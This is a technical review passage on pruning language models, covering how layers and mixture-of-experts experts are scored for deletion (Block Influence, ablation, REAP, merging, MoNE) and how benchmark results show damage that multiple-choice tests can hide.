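Each layer adds a term to the residual stream and takes the sum so far as its input, so deleting a layer also changes all the later terms. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, point out that if the terms were independent, a model with 80 of them could lose almost any one with little harm. They predicted that deletion would do least harm where a layer changes the stream only slightly, and near the output, where few later layers would be affected.

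### How to score a layer

The most common score measures how much a layer turns the stream. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call it Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell+1}}{\|x_\ell\|\,\|x_{\ell+1}\|}\right],$$

where the average runs over the tokens of the calibration set. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output. A layer that leaves the direction of the stream unchanged scores 0, even if it doubles the stream's length.

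Ablation deletes the layer and measures the rise in loss or perplexity, or the fall in accuracy. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, use the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses:

$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\, 0)}{A - r},$$

where $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-\ell}$ its accuracy without the layer and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. A negative score means that the model does better without the layer.

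The gradient-based score for a whole layer is gradient times activation. It equals $-\partial L/\partial \alpha_\ell$, where $\alpha_\ell$ is a switch, normally 1, that multiplies the layer's output.

Block Influence scores all layers in one forward pass over the calibration set. Hinostroza and colleagues deleted a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers, recomputing the scores after every deletion. This took 9 minutes on average with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with accuracy ablation. A gradient-based score took 10.4 hours, although in theory it needs far fewer passes than ablation.

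### The 2024 experiments

Men and colleagues ranked the layers of four models by Block Influence, deleted the lowest-ranked ones and did no fine-tuning. They tested the models on 13 benchmarks. Most were multiple-choice, but XSum tests summarization of news articles.

| Model | Weights removed | Average score, before | Average score, after | XSum, before | XSum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 27.1% | 47.8 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 0.7 |
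| Llama2-13B | 24.6% | 55.1 | 50.5 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 57.7 | 49.1 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 62.3 | 54.4 | 25.0 | 15.1 |

The models kept between 85% and 92% of their average score. Llama2-7B kept only 73% when pruned with a gradient-based method that removes narrower structures. Men and colleagues concluded that language models have more redundancy in depth than in width. But both 7-billion-weight models almost completely lost the ability to write summaries, which the averages don't show.

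The last layer was an exception to the rule that late layers are expendable. Deleting it raised the perplexity of Llama2-7B from 7.60 to 13.37, and nearly all of the increase came from removing its feed-forward network. Men and colleagues suggest that this network is part of the final step that turns the residual stream into a prediction.

Gromov and colleagues deleted layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. They scored each run of $n$ neighbouring layers by the angle between the residual stream at its start and at its end. They deleted the run with the smallest angle, then optionally "healed" the model by fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

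As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at 45% to 55% of layers removed for the Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a text, followed a similar pattern. Healing improved these scores only modestly but greatly improved the prediction of ordinary text.

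Healing also made the score almost irrelevant. Gromov and colleagues tried deleting the deepest layers, except the last, without using a score. The accuracy of Llama-2-70B quickly collapsed without healing, but with healing it came close to that of the model pruned by angle.

However, Llama-2-70B's scores on two benchmarks, GSM8K and HellaSwag, fell as soon as any layers were removed. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems for which the model has to write out a solution, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Scores on MMLU did not fall as early, even when the model had to write out its reasoning, so Gromov and colleagues suspected that deep layers matter for reasoning rather than for long answers as such.

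### What deep layers do

Later experiments found that deep layers do contribute to predictions, though they have little effect on one another. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly changed what later layers added to the residual stream and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. They conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the current prediction.

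This may explain why multiple-choice scores fall so little when layers are deleted. The evaluator only compares the probabilities of a few given answers, and a slightly degraded prediction often still ranks the right one first. When the model writes a solution itself, it receives each token back as input, so one wrong digit can spoil everything after it. Pruning individual weights has a similar effect. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to delete half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on questions the intact model had answered correctly both in free form and as multiple choice. For 39% of these questions in Swahili, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but no longer produce it.

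Mathematics also depends on particular layers. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, zeroed one layer at a time. Zeroing layer 23 in Qwen-2.5-7B, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, cut accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 60% to 80%. The largest drops on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were 10% to 30%. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions given three kinds of further training. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports sharp falls on GSM8K when middle and deep layers are missing.

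Deleting layers damages a model's basic arithmetic. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, describe a pruned model that multiplied 32 chickens by 6 eggs and got 364. They asked three models for the first token of the answer to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, which requires no written reasoning. Deleting a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning brought it back to only 51.1%. Deleting certain layers also led to unbalanced parentheses in code.

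Shrestha and colleagues then fine-tuned all the remaining weights on GSM8K training problems, with solutions written by the intact models. GSM8K accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5% for the pruned Llama model, which had scored 79.3% before pruning, and from 2.1% to 65.2% for the pruned Qwen model, which had scored 89.4%. Much longer training may help more. They also tested a Llama model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens. It kept roughly half of its original GSM8K accuracy, but its developers report better results after further training stages that the public version has not had.

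Long chains of reasoning fail after even fewer layers are removed. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned Qwen3-8B by Block Influence and tested it on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Removing 10% of the layers reduced its accuracy to near zero, while its MMLU score declined only gradually. The intact model did better the more tokens it could use for thinking, but with two or three layers missing, extra thinking stopped helping. With two layers missing, every answer got stuck repeating text, compared with one in ten for the intact model. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the repetition but did not restore the accuracy. Thirty problems are a small test, but the pruned models also did worse on 500 other mathematics problems.

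### A small turn that decides the answer

Each of these layers either looked removable by Block Influence or was in the part of the model where Block Influence finds the most candidates for removal. The score fails when a later layer amplifies a small change. In a simplified example without normalisation, the stream starts as the four numbers (10, 0, 0, 0), and the model answers "yes" if the third number is positive at the end.

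1. Layer 1 adds 0.1 to the second number, giving (10, 0.1, 0, 0).
2. Layer 2 adds 100 times the second number, minus 5, to the third. This gives (10, 0.1, 5, 0).
3. Layer 3 adds 10 to the fourth number, giving (10, 0.1, 5, 10).

| Layer | Block Influence | Third number without the layer | Gradient-based estimate of its fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | −5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.106 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.255 | 5 | 0 |

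Block Influence ranks the layers in exactly the wrong order. Layer 1 barely changes the direction of the residual stream, but removing it flips the answer from "yes" to "no". Layer 3 changes the direction most, but removing it has no effect on the answer. The gradient scores all three layers correctly because layer 2, which it passes back through, is linear in this example.

Hinostroza and colleagues proved that for any set of distinct labelled inputs and any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has that score and whose accuracy drops to zero without that layer. In practice, layer 16 of OLMo, an open model, has a very low cosine score, but deleting it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. In three models, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy after deletion was −0.46, −0.23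 and −0.15.

They also removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers without fine-tuning, using several scores to choose which ones. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, first with layers chosen separately for each benchmark using its own training questions, then with the same layers removed for all eight, chosen using a mixture of those questions.

| Score | Chosen per benchmark | Chosen once for all |
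|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Fall in accuracy on ablation | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Rise in perplexity on ablation | 54.9 | 47.1 |
| Gradient-based | 52.4 | 56.1 |

Accuracy ablation has an advantage here because its calibration questions closely resemble the test. When Hinostroza and colleagues computed it on general web text, average accuracy was only 50.2, whereas pruning by cosine similarity kept accuracy near 60 whichever text they used. The gradient-based score, which was perfect in the toy example, did badly on a real model.

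Choosing layers with a better score also changes conclusions about what deep layers do. With accuracy ablation, Llama-3-8B kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers. The immediate decline that Gromov and colleagues saw on HellaSwag may therefore be largely due to the score they used to choose layers. Accuracy on GSM8K held up for only about two layer deletions.

The layers chosen also depend on how the experimenter tests for similarity. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two ways of finding a redundant layer in Qwen3-8B. One looks for layers with similar activations. The other swaps two layers and measures how much the model's predictions change. Deleting three layers raised perplexity by 24.3% with the first method and 10.2% with the second.

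The choice of layers again mattered less after healing. Hinostroza and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, deleting a random quarter of the layers worked about as well as choosing them by score. But when half the layers were deleted, the healed models scored 42.2 with accuracy ablation, 31.2 with cosine similarity and 20.5 with random deletion, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

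### Choosing layers jointly

Ranking layers one by one ignores how deletions combine. Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, a paper from the company Multiverse Computing, give each layer a cost and each pair of layers a further cost, and look for the cheapest set. They put the switch $\alpha_i$ on every layer and record $g_i(s)$, the derivative of the loss on calibration sample $s$ with respect to that switch. From $m$ samples they estimate a matrix

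$$H_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s} g_i(s)\, g_j(s).$$

With $x_i = 1$ if layer $i$ goes and 0 if it stays, they minimise

$$\sum_i H_{ii}\,x_i + 2\sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\,x_i x_j \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i x_i = M,$$

where $M$ is the number of layers to delete. This has the form of the Ising model in physics, in which magnets point up or down and every pair contributes to the total energy. Only the pair terms make it harder than a ranking.

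The objective is the average over samples of $\big(\sum_i x_i\, g_i(s)\big)^2$, the squared first-order change in loss from deleting the whole set. Suppose that on two samples layer A has derivatives 1 and −1, layer B has −1 and 1, and layer C has 0.5 and 0.5. Individually, the layers score 1, 1 and 0.25, so ranking them and deleting the two with the lowest scores removes C and either A or B, for a joint score of 1.25. Deleting A and B together scores 0 because their effects cancel on both samples.

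However, the pair terms do not detect layers that back each other up. If two layers do this like the units $a$ and $b$ in the earlier example, both derivatives are zero on every sample, so their joint score is zero and the method would delete both.

Jansen and colleagues left out the first-order term of the expansion. Restoring it on Qwen3-14B, with 12 of 40 layers deleted, lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.8% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. They suspect that the term outweighs the interactions.

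There are 29 billion ways to delete 8 of 80 layers, and checking them all took about two days on one graphics card. For 40 layers there are about $10^{23}$, so they used an approximate search, which takes seconds and found the best set in every case they could check. The table compares the resulting versions of Llama-3.3-70B with versions pruned by Block Influence, all without retraining.

| Layers deleted | MMLU: joint | MMLU: ranked | HellaSwag: joint | HellaSwag: ranked | GSM8K: joint | GSM8K: ranked |
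|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 82.6 | 90.1 |
| 16 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 74.9 |
| 24 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| 32 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 39.0 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 76.9 | 54.0 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Joint selection matches or trails the Block Influence ranking for up to 24 deleted layers. With 40 deleted, it leads by 23 points on MMLU, although neither pruned model can solve word problems any more. The two methods removed almost the same 40 layers. Block Influence removed layers 37 to 76, while joint selection kept 37, 38, 39 and 42 and instead removed 29 and the last three, including the final layer, which Gromov and colleagues had advised never to drop.

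Retraining shrinks the difference between joint selection and the ranking. With 12 layers deleted, Qwen3-14B scored 71.8 on MMLU using joint selection and 61.6 using the ranking. After a day of retraining, the scores were 69.3 and 66.0, and the ranking led on four of the other five benchmarks. The choice of calibration text mattered more than the choice of method. When Wikipedia articles replaced chat examples, joint selection scored only 27.1 before retraining.

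The set of layers scored as least harmful to remove is also not reliably the best one to remove. Jansen and colleagues deleted two of the expert layers from Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model from Nvidia that gets 89% on the 2025 AIME problems. The model got 44.7% without the pair scored as least harmful, 86.3% without the second-ranked pair, and 61.1% without the pair chosen by Block Influence. They benchmarked several candidate pairs and picked the best by hand, but tested only one pair from Block Influence. On a broader set of six benchmarks, the average was 66.2 for their pick, 63.2 for Block Influence and 70.4 for the intact model.

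## Whole experts: from counting use to weighing output

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of each layer is split into separate experts, so an engineer can delete some and keep the rest of the layer. The experts hold nearly all the weights, about 45 of 47 billion in Mixtral. Newer models have 64 to several hundred smaller experts per layer.

The oldest way to choose which experts to prune is to count how often the router picks each one and delete the least used. Developers usually train these models with a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, but use remains very uneven, according to *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026). Counting works tolerably if most experts are kept. In that range, quality declines smoothly as more experts are removed, according to *FN-Prune* (2026). But a count ignores what an expert computes,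 which matters a great deal in the largest models.

### What deleting one expert does to a layer

When a token would have gone to a deleted expert, the router sends it to the next-highest-scoring expert instead. The gate weights of the other active experts change too, because the weights are normalized across all active experts.

Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, and the router gives experts A, B and C scores of 6, 4 and 2. It picks A and B, with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the three experts' outputs are the single numbers 2, 5 and 4, the layer's output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. If B is pruned, the router picks A and C, with gate weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. Pruning B therefore lowers the output by only 0.7, although B contributed 2.

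Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, derive the general form. Let $S$ be the set of experts picked for a token, $j$ the deleted expert, $r$ its replacement, and $\tilde g$ the gate weights after the deletion. Subtracting the new output from the old one gives

$$y - y^{(-j)} = g_j E_j + \rho_j, \qquad \rho_j = \sum_{i \in S,\, i \neq j} (g_i - \tilde g_i)\,E_i \;-\; \tilde g_r E_r.$$

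The term $g_j E_j$ is the removed contribution. The rerouting residual $\rho_j$ accounts for the surviving experts' changed gate weights and the replacement's output. In the example, the removed contribution is 2 and the residual is (0.6 − 0.75) × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = −1.3, so their sum is 0.7.

The exact damage from deleting $j$ is the length of this whole change, added up over all calibration tokens that use $j$. To compute it, the pruner has to rerun the router's choice for every expert it considers deleting. Dropping the residual leaves an estimate that a single pass over the calibration set supplies for all experts at once:

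$$\hat D_j = \sum_{t:\, j \in S_t} g_{j,t}\, \|E_{j,t}\|.$$

For the token in the example, the estimate is 2 and the exact damage is 0.7, so the residual can be large. But pruning requires only a correct ranking. Liu and colleagues ranked the experts of four models both ways, using about half a million tokens of C4 web text, and compared the experts that each ranking would delete at pruning rates of 25% and 50%. The overlap was close to 95% or higher in most cases. The lowest was about 85%, for Qwen3-30B at the 25% rate, where two random choices would share 25%.

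This supports ignoring the residual when removing one expert. It is weaker evidence for ignoring it when removing half the experts together, because the replacement may be removed too. The "exact" damage is also measured at the layer's output, as in Wanda, and a large change there does not necessarily affect the model's answer.

### Trying every set of experts

Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, few enough to measure the damage from deleting several at once. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Experts are Equal*, recorded each layer's inputs and outputs on 128 passages of web text. For each layer, they tried all 28 ways of keeping six experts, or all 70 ways of keeping four, and chose the set whose output came closest to the original. This reconstruction search accounts for the rerouting. Pruning the whole model took 30 minutes when keeping six experts per layer and 90 minutes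 when keeping four.

The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, where the intact model scored 67.6%.

| Experts kept per layer | Reconstruction search | Random choice | Most frequently used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| 4 of 8 | 59.6 | 56.4 | 55.8 |

Keeping the most used experts did worse than keeping random ones, and the same was true in the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral. The search beat random choice, but only by about one point when two experts were deleted. With four deleted, it also scored higher on average than Wanda did after removing half the weights in a GPU-friendly pattern (59.6 against 57.5), though Wanda kept more accuracy on MMLU.

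The search also protected some abilities much better than others. With two experts deleted per layer, the average multiple-choice score fell by about three points, while accuracy on GSM8K's math word problems fell from 58.6% to 41.0%. Lu and colleagues attributed the larger drop to the general web text they had used for calibration.

Exhaustive search is infeasible for newer models, because a layer with 128 experts has about $2 \times 10^{37}$ ways to keep half of them. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) instead uses a step-by-step optimisation. It gives an expert a high score if putting more weight on that expert would move the layer's current output toward the original, and it updates the scores as the mixture changes. Ranking the experts once by a fixed score is a first-order approximation of this procedure.

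### Four scores and two experts

The estimate $\hat D_j$ combines how often the router picks an expert, how much weight it gives the expert, and how large the expert's output is. Liu and colleagues turn these three factors into a family of scores:

$$S_j(b, \alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}} \sum_{t:\, j \in S_t} g_{j,t}^{\,\alpha}\, \|E_{j,t}\|^{\,\beta},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of calibration tokens that use expert $j$. Setting $b = 0$ gives a total over those tokens and $b = 1$ an average. Setting $\alpha = 0$ ignores the gate weight, and $\beta = 0$ ignores the output.

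Four published scores belong to this family. Frequency counts how often an expert is used, SEER adds up its gate weights, and EAN (expert activation norm) adds up the norms of its outputs. REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning) multiplies the gate weight by the output norm for each token that uses the expert, then averages the products.

In an invented example, a workhorse expert handles 1,000 calibration tokens, each with a gate weight of 0.1 and an output of length 2. A specialist expert handles only 20, each with a gate weight of 0.5 and an output of length 10.

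| Score | $(b, \alpha, \beta)$ | Workhorse | Specialist | Deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | (0, 0, 0) | 1,000 | 20 | Specialist |
| SEER | (0, 1, 0) | 100 | 10 | Specialist |
| EAN | (0, 0, 1) | 2,000 | 200 | Specialist |
| Estimated damage $\hat D_j$ | (0, 1, 1) | 200 | 100 | Specialist |
| REAP | (1, 1, 1) | 0.2 | 5 | Workhorse |

Only REAP keeps the specialist, even though the estimated damage $\hat D_j$ is twice as large for the workhorse. The two differ because REAP measures the damage per token that uses the expert, whereas $\hat D_j$ measures the total over the calibration set.

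Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) chose the average in *REAP the Experts* because, they argue, a total mostly reflects how often the router picks an expert, which puts rare specialists at risk even if they contribute a lot when active. The total is the natural quantity to minimise when errors on all tokens matter equally and the calibration text resembles the real workload, but the average is safer when a few rare tokens decide whether a computer program runs.

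Their reason for including the gate weight comes from the replacement. The promoted expert $r$ gets a gate weight no larger than that of the deleted expert $j$, so swapping one for the other changes the output by at most

$$\| g_j E_j - \tilde g_r E_r \| \;\le\; g_j \big( \|E_j\| + \|E_r\| \big).$$

The replacement expert varies from token to token, so $\|E_r\|$ is not known in advance. A small $g_j$ limits the damage whichever expert is the replacement. In the earlier example, the bound is 0.4 × (5 + 4) = 3.6 and the actual change from the swap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the bound is loose.

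Liu and colleagues found that no score was best in every case. If the calibration text matches the intended task, they recommend totals that include the gate weight. If the task is unknown, they recommend MAN, an average of output length without the gate weight.

All of these scores work only if the experts differ. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) points out that in some models the router spreads tokens almost evenly. The standard scores are then nearly equal, so the choice of which experts to delete becomes arbitrary.

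### REAP on models of up to a trillion weights

Lasby and colleagues tested REAP on models with about 20 billion to a trillion weights, deleting 25% or 50% of the experts in every layer without retraining. The largest model was Kimi-K2, which has 384 experts per layer. Its calibration set was 12,228 samples of code, function calls, records of software agents at work and general web text. The table shows the scores with half the experts deleted, where 1 is perfect.

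| Test | Intact Kimi-K2 | REAP | EAN | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, average of two benchmarks | 0.631 | 0.624 | 0.487 | 0.056 |
| Fixing bugs in real software projects | 0.554 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.000 |
| Tool use, all types | 0.666 | 0.564 | 0.573 | 0.218 |
| Tool use over several turns of conversation | 0.355 | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.003 |
| Multiple choice, average of eight benchmarks | 0.780 | 0.643 | 0.587 | 0.439 |

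Even at the 25% rate, the model pruned by frequency fixed none of the bugs. The same method did less damage to the much smaller Qwen3-30B, which scored 0.452 on coding after losing half its experts, compared with 0.541 when pruned with REAP and 0.558 when intact. A test on a small model can therefore badly understate the risk of pruning by frequency.

REAP's coding result is remarkable for a model that has lost half its experts, but multiple-choice accuracy fell by almost 14 points and the score for tool use over several turns fell by more than half. Lasby and colleagues report an average tool-use loss of 5.9 points across their two largest models, which combines a loss of 1.6 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B with 10.2 for Kimi-K2. The calibration set contained function calls, so the loss is not simply due to a lack of relevant text. They describe the pruned models as near-lossless only on code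 generation.

Storing weights in fewer bits is a more efficient first step in shrinking a model than pruning experts. Lasby and colleagues cut Qwen3-30B to a quarter of its size by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16, and its score on a coding benchmark fell from 81.4 to 80.5. Deleting half the experts instead saved less memory and lowered the score to 78.0. Expert pruning becomes useful when the model must shrink further. Combining it with 4-bit storage reduced the model to an eighth of its original size and scored 77.6, whereas 2-bit storage alone gave the same size and scored 28.6.

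### Merging experts

Instead of deleting experts, an engineer can merge them by grouping similar experts and averaging each group's weights into a single expert. This seems less destructive, since every expert contributes to the merged weights. Merging had done better in earlier comparisons based on perplexity and multiple-choice tests.

Lasby and colleagues argue that merging destroys something the router supplies. Suppose the router picks experts $i$ and $j$ for a token. Their joint contribution is

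$$g_i E_i + g_j E_j = (g_i + g_j)\big[\, r E_i + (1-r) E_j \,\big], \qquad r = \frac{g_i}{g_i + g_j}.$$

The router chooses a new ratio $r$ for each token. A merged expert has to use one fixed mixture $\alpha E_i + (1-\alpha) E_j$ for all tokens, and common merging methods multiply it by the summed gate weight $g_i + g_j$. The best $\alpha$ is the average of $r$, which leaves a mean squared error of roughly

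$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\big] \cdot \mathrm{Var}(r) \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\|E_i - E_j\|^2.$$

For example, let $E_i$ always output 10 and $E_j$ always output −10. On one token the gate weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so the pair contributes 4. On another token they are 0.1 and 0.5, and the pair contributes −4. The best fixed mixture is half of each, so the merged expert outputs 0 on both tokens.

The derivation assumes that averaging two experts' weights averages their outputs, which is only approximately true. It also doesn't prove that pruning is better, since pruning introduces its own errors on every token that used the deleted expert. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither method is always better. They expect merging to work least well in models with many experts per layer, where the router combines many small contributions in varying proportions.

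Their experiments compared REAP with two merging methods. HC-SMoE groups experts whose average outputs are alike, and M-SMoE groups experts that receive similar gate weights. The table shows versions compressed by 50%. REAP and HC-SMoE removed half the experts in every layer, while M-SMoE varied the number by layer according to how often the router used the experts.

| Model | Version | Code | Creative writing | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
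|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Intact | 0.558 | 0.811 | 0.887 | 0.721 |
| | REAP | 0.541 | 0.718 | 0.857 | 0.503 |
| | HC-SMoE | 0.364 | 0.008 | 0.728 | 0.542 |
| | M-SMoE | 0.397 | 0.725 | 0.831 | 0.451 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Intact | 0.580 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.747 |
| | REAP | 0.515 | 0.754 | 0.857 | 0.554 |
| | HC-SMoE | 0.419 | 0.593 | 0.700 | 0.564 |
| | M-SMoE | 0.284 | 0.391 | 0.465 | 0.444 |

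Merging's reputation for doing well on multiple choice comes from HC-SMoE, which has the highest score in that column for both models. M-SMoE has the lowest. Yet HC-SMoE left Qwen3-30B almost unable to write a story, and REAP scored well above HC-SMoE in every column where the model has to produce text.

### Why multiple choice hides the damage

Lasby and colleagues suggest that an averaged expert is good enough for choosing among given answers. But when the model generates text, small errors can build up from token to token, as in the experiments with deleted layers.

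To look for this build-up, they gave 100 coding prompts to versions of Qwen3-30B that had lost half their experts. Early in a reply, every version's predictions were close to the intact model's, but the merged versions then drifted away faster than the version pruned by REAP. The merged versions' text was also more repetitive and less probable under the intact model.

The way HC-SMoE groups experts may add to the problem. It leaves many experts untouched and merges the rest in a few groups of several dozen, so it already resembles pruning with some poorly merged experts added. Capping the groups at 32 experts did not help, and coding accuracy fell sharply.

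Another merging method, REAM, does not sum the gate weights. It selects the experts with the highest REAP scores, averages the others into them, and keeps only the selected experts' gate weights. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared REAM with REAP on five tasks from the products of Hostinger, a web-hosting company, with 2,000 test cases per task. Both methods keep almost the same experts, so the comparison isolates the effect of averaging the others into them.

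The table shows the percentage of the intact model's score that remained after pruning. Three of the tasks require a short answer, such as a product category or a brand name. In the other two, the model writes a description of a web domain or a complete marketing email in HTML.

| Model | Experts removed | Short answers: REAP | Short answers: REAM | Writing: REAP | Writing: REAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
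| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 101.5 | 97.7 | 93.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 99.1 | 98.2 | 70.3 | 51.8 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 25% | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 50% | 79.9 | 79.0 | 42.8 | 28.5 |

REAP was significantly better in 16 of the 20 single-task comparisons, and REAM in 2. Since REAM does not sum gate weights, the fixed-ratio argument cannot fully explain this result. Averaging other experts into a good one seems to harm it directly. On academic benchmarks for the same Qwen3 model, REAP and REAM had scored within a point of each other.

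Most of the lost quality came from breaking the required format. In the emails, failures such as invalid data structures, broken mobile layouts and endless text caused about 90% to 95% of each significant loss. Many failed descriptions in other languages began with an English phrase copied from the prompt. Rasymas and Kvedaras compressed each model only once per setting, and the Nemotron writing scores are noisy because even the intact model scored just 12.8 out of 100 on emails. Pruning keeps its advantage when the email task is excluded, with REAP winning 12 of 16 comparisons and REAM winning 2.

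Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage from pruning that coding tests detect, and vice versa. When Liu and colleagues deleted the 25% of Qwen3-30B's experts used least on web text, multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 0.737 to 0.732, but accuracy on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark, fell from 0.871 to zero. Kimi-K2 pruned by REAP kept its coding performance but lost 14 points on multiple choice.

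### Replacing an expert with a constant

*MoNE* (mixture of novices and experts; Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) deletes an expert's weights but keeps a single vector, called a novice, that stores the expert's average output on the calibration set. The router is unchanged. When it selects a deleted expert, the layer uses the novice multiplied by the usual gate weight. The novice takes up almost no memory. The same idea applies to a unit with steady output, whose average contribution can be added to the next layer's biases before the unit is deleted.

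The router promotes no replacement and the gate weights stay the same, so the rerouting residual disappears. If $\bar E_j$ is the average output, the change on a token that uses expert $j$ is

$$y - y^{(-j)} = g_j \big( E_j - \bar E_j \big).$$

The damage now depends on how much the expert's output varies, so MoNE's score multiplies the spread of the output by the average gate weight over the tokens that use the expert. Zhang and colleagues call the gate factor "frequency", but it does not count how often the router picks the expert, because it is averaged over only those tokens. REAP's score is similar but uses the length of the output instead of its spread. An expert with a large but nearly constant output would score high under REAP, although MoNE could replace it with almost no damage.

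With 25% of its experts replaced, the small model OLMoE averaged 61.0% on nine multiple-choice tasks, compared with 66.6% before pruning and 58.3% with the best competing method. Larger models lost less. Qwen2-57B fell from 71.9% to 71.8%, though a method that prunes narrower structures did equally well. Zhang and colleagues found that the highest pruning rate that lowered accuracy by no more than one point was 16% for OLMoE and about 25% for the two largest models.

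Retraining removed most of the advantage, as it did for filters and layers. After 2 billion tokens of further training, OLMoE pruned with MoNE scored 64.2%. A version pruned by gate scores alone rose from 50.1% to 64.1%.

None of these experiments requires the model to write code or solve a problem in its own words. Liu and colleagues ran such a test, using MoNE's score to choose which experts to delete but without adding the constants. After calibration on web text, Qwen3-30B scored zero on coding, as it did when they chose experts by frequency. It is unknown whether adding the constants would have prevented this.

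### Gate weights after experts are switched off

Two pruned models can contain the same experts and still behave very differently. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (November 2026), Cheng, Jia and colleagues traced this to the gate weights. In Qwen3 and IBM's Granite models, the gate weights of the picked experts always add up to 1, as in the example with experts A, B and C. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2, each gate weight is the expert's share among all the experts in the layer, including those the router did not pick, so the weights of the picked experts add up to less than 1.

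Using the wrong normalization rule for gate weights changes the scale of the expert output in every layer. If the surviving experts' gate weights add up to 0.25 in a model like DeepSeek-V2, rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the experts' output four times as large relative to the residual stream, and this happens again in the next layer.

Cheng and colleagues switched off the least-activated half of the experts in five models and handled the gate weights in four ways. They either let the router promote other experts as replacements or left the places empty. The table shows the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

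| Model | Intact | Replacements, model's own rule | Replacements, weights never rescaled | Empty places, old weights kept | Empty places, weights rescaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.89 | 232.77 | 352.42 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.00 | 45.20 | 16.64 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.89 | 44.26 | 10,301.60 | 112.63 | 73.98 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | 9.22 | 73.28 | 4,095.87 | 256.08 | 186.57 |
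| Qwen3-30B | 8.01 | 10.90 | 111.84 | 11.23 | 11.54 |

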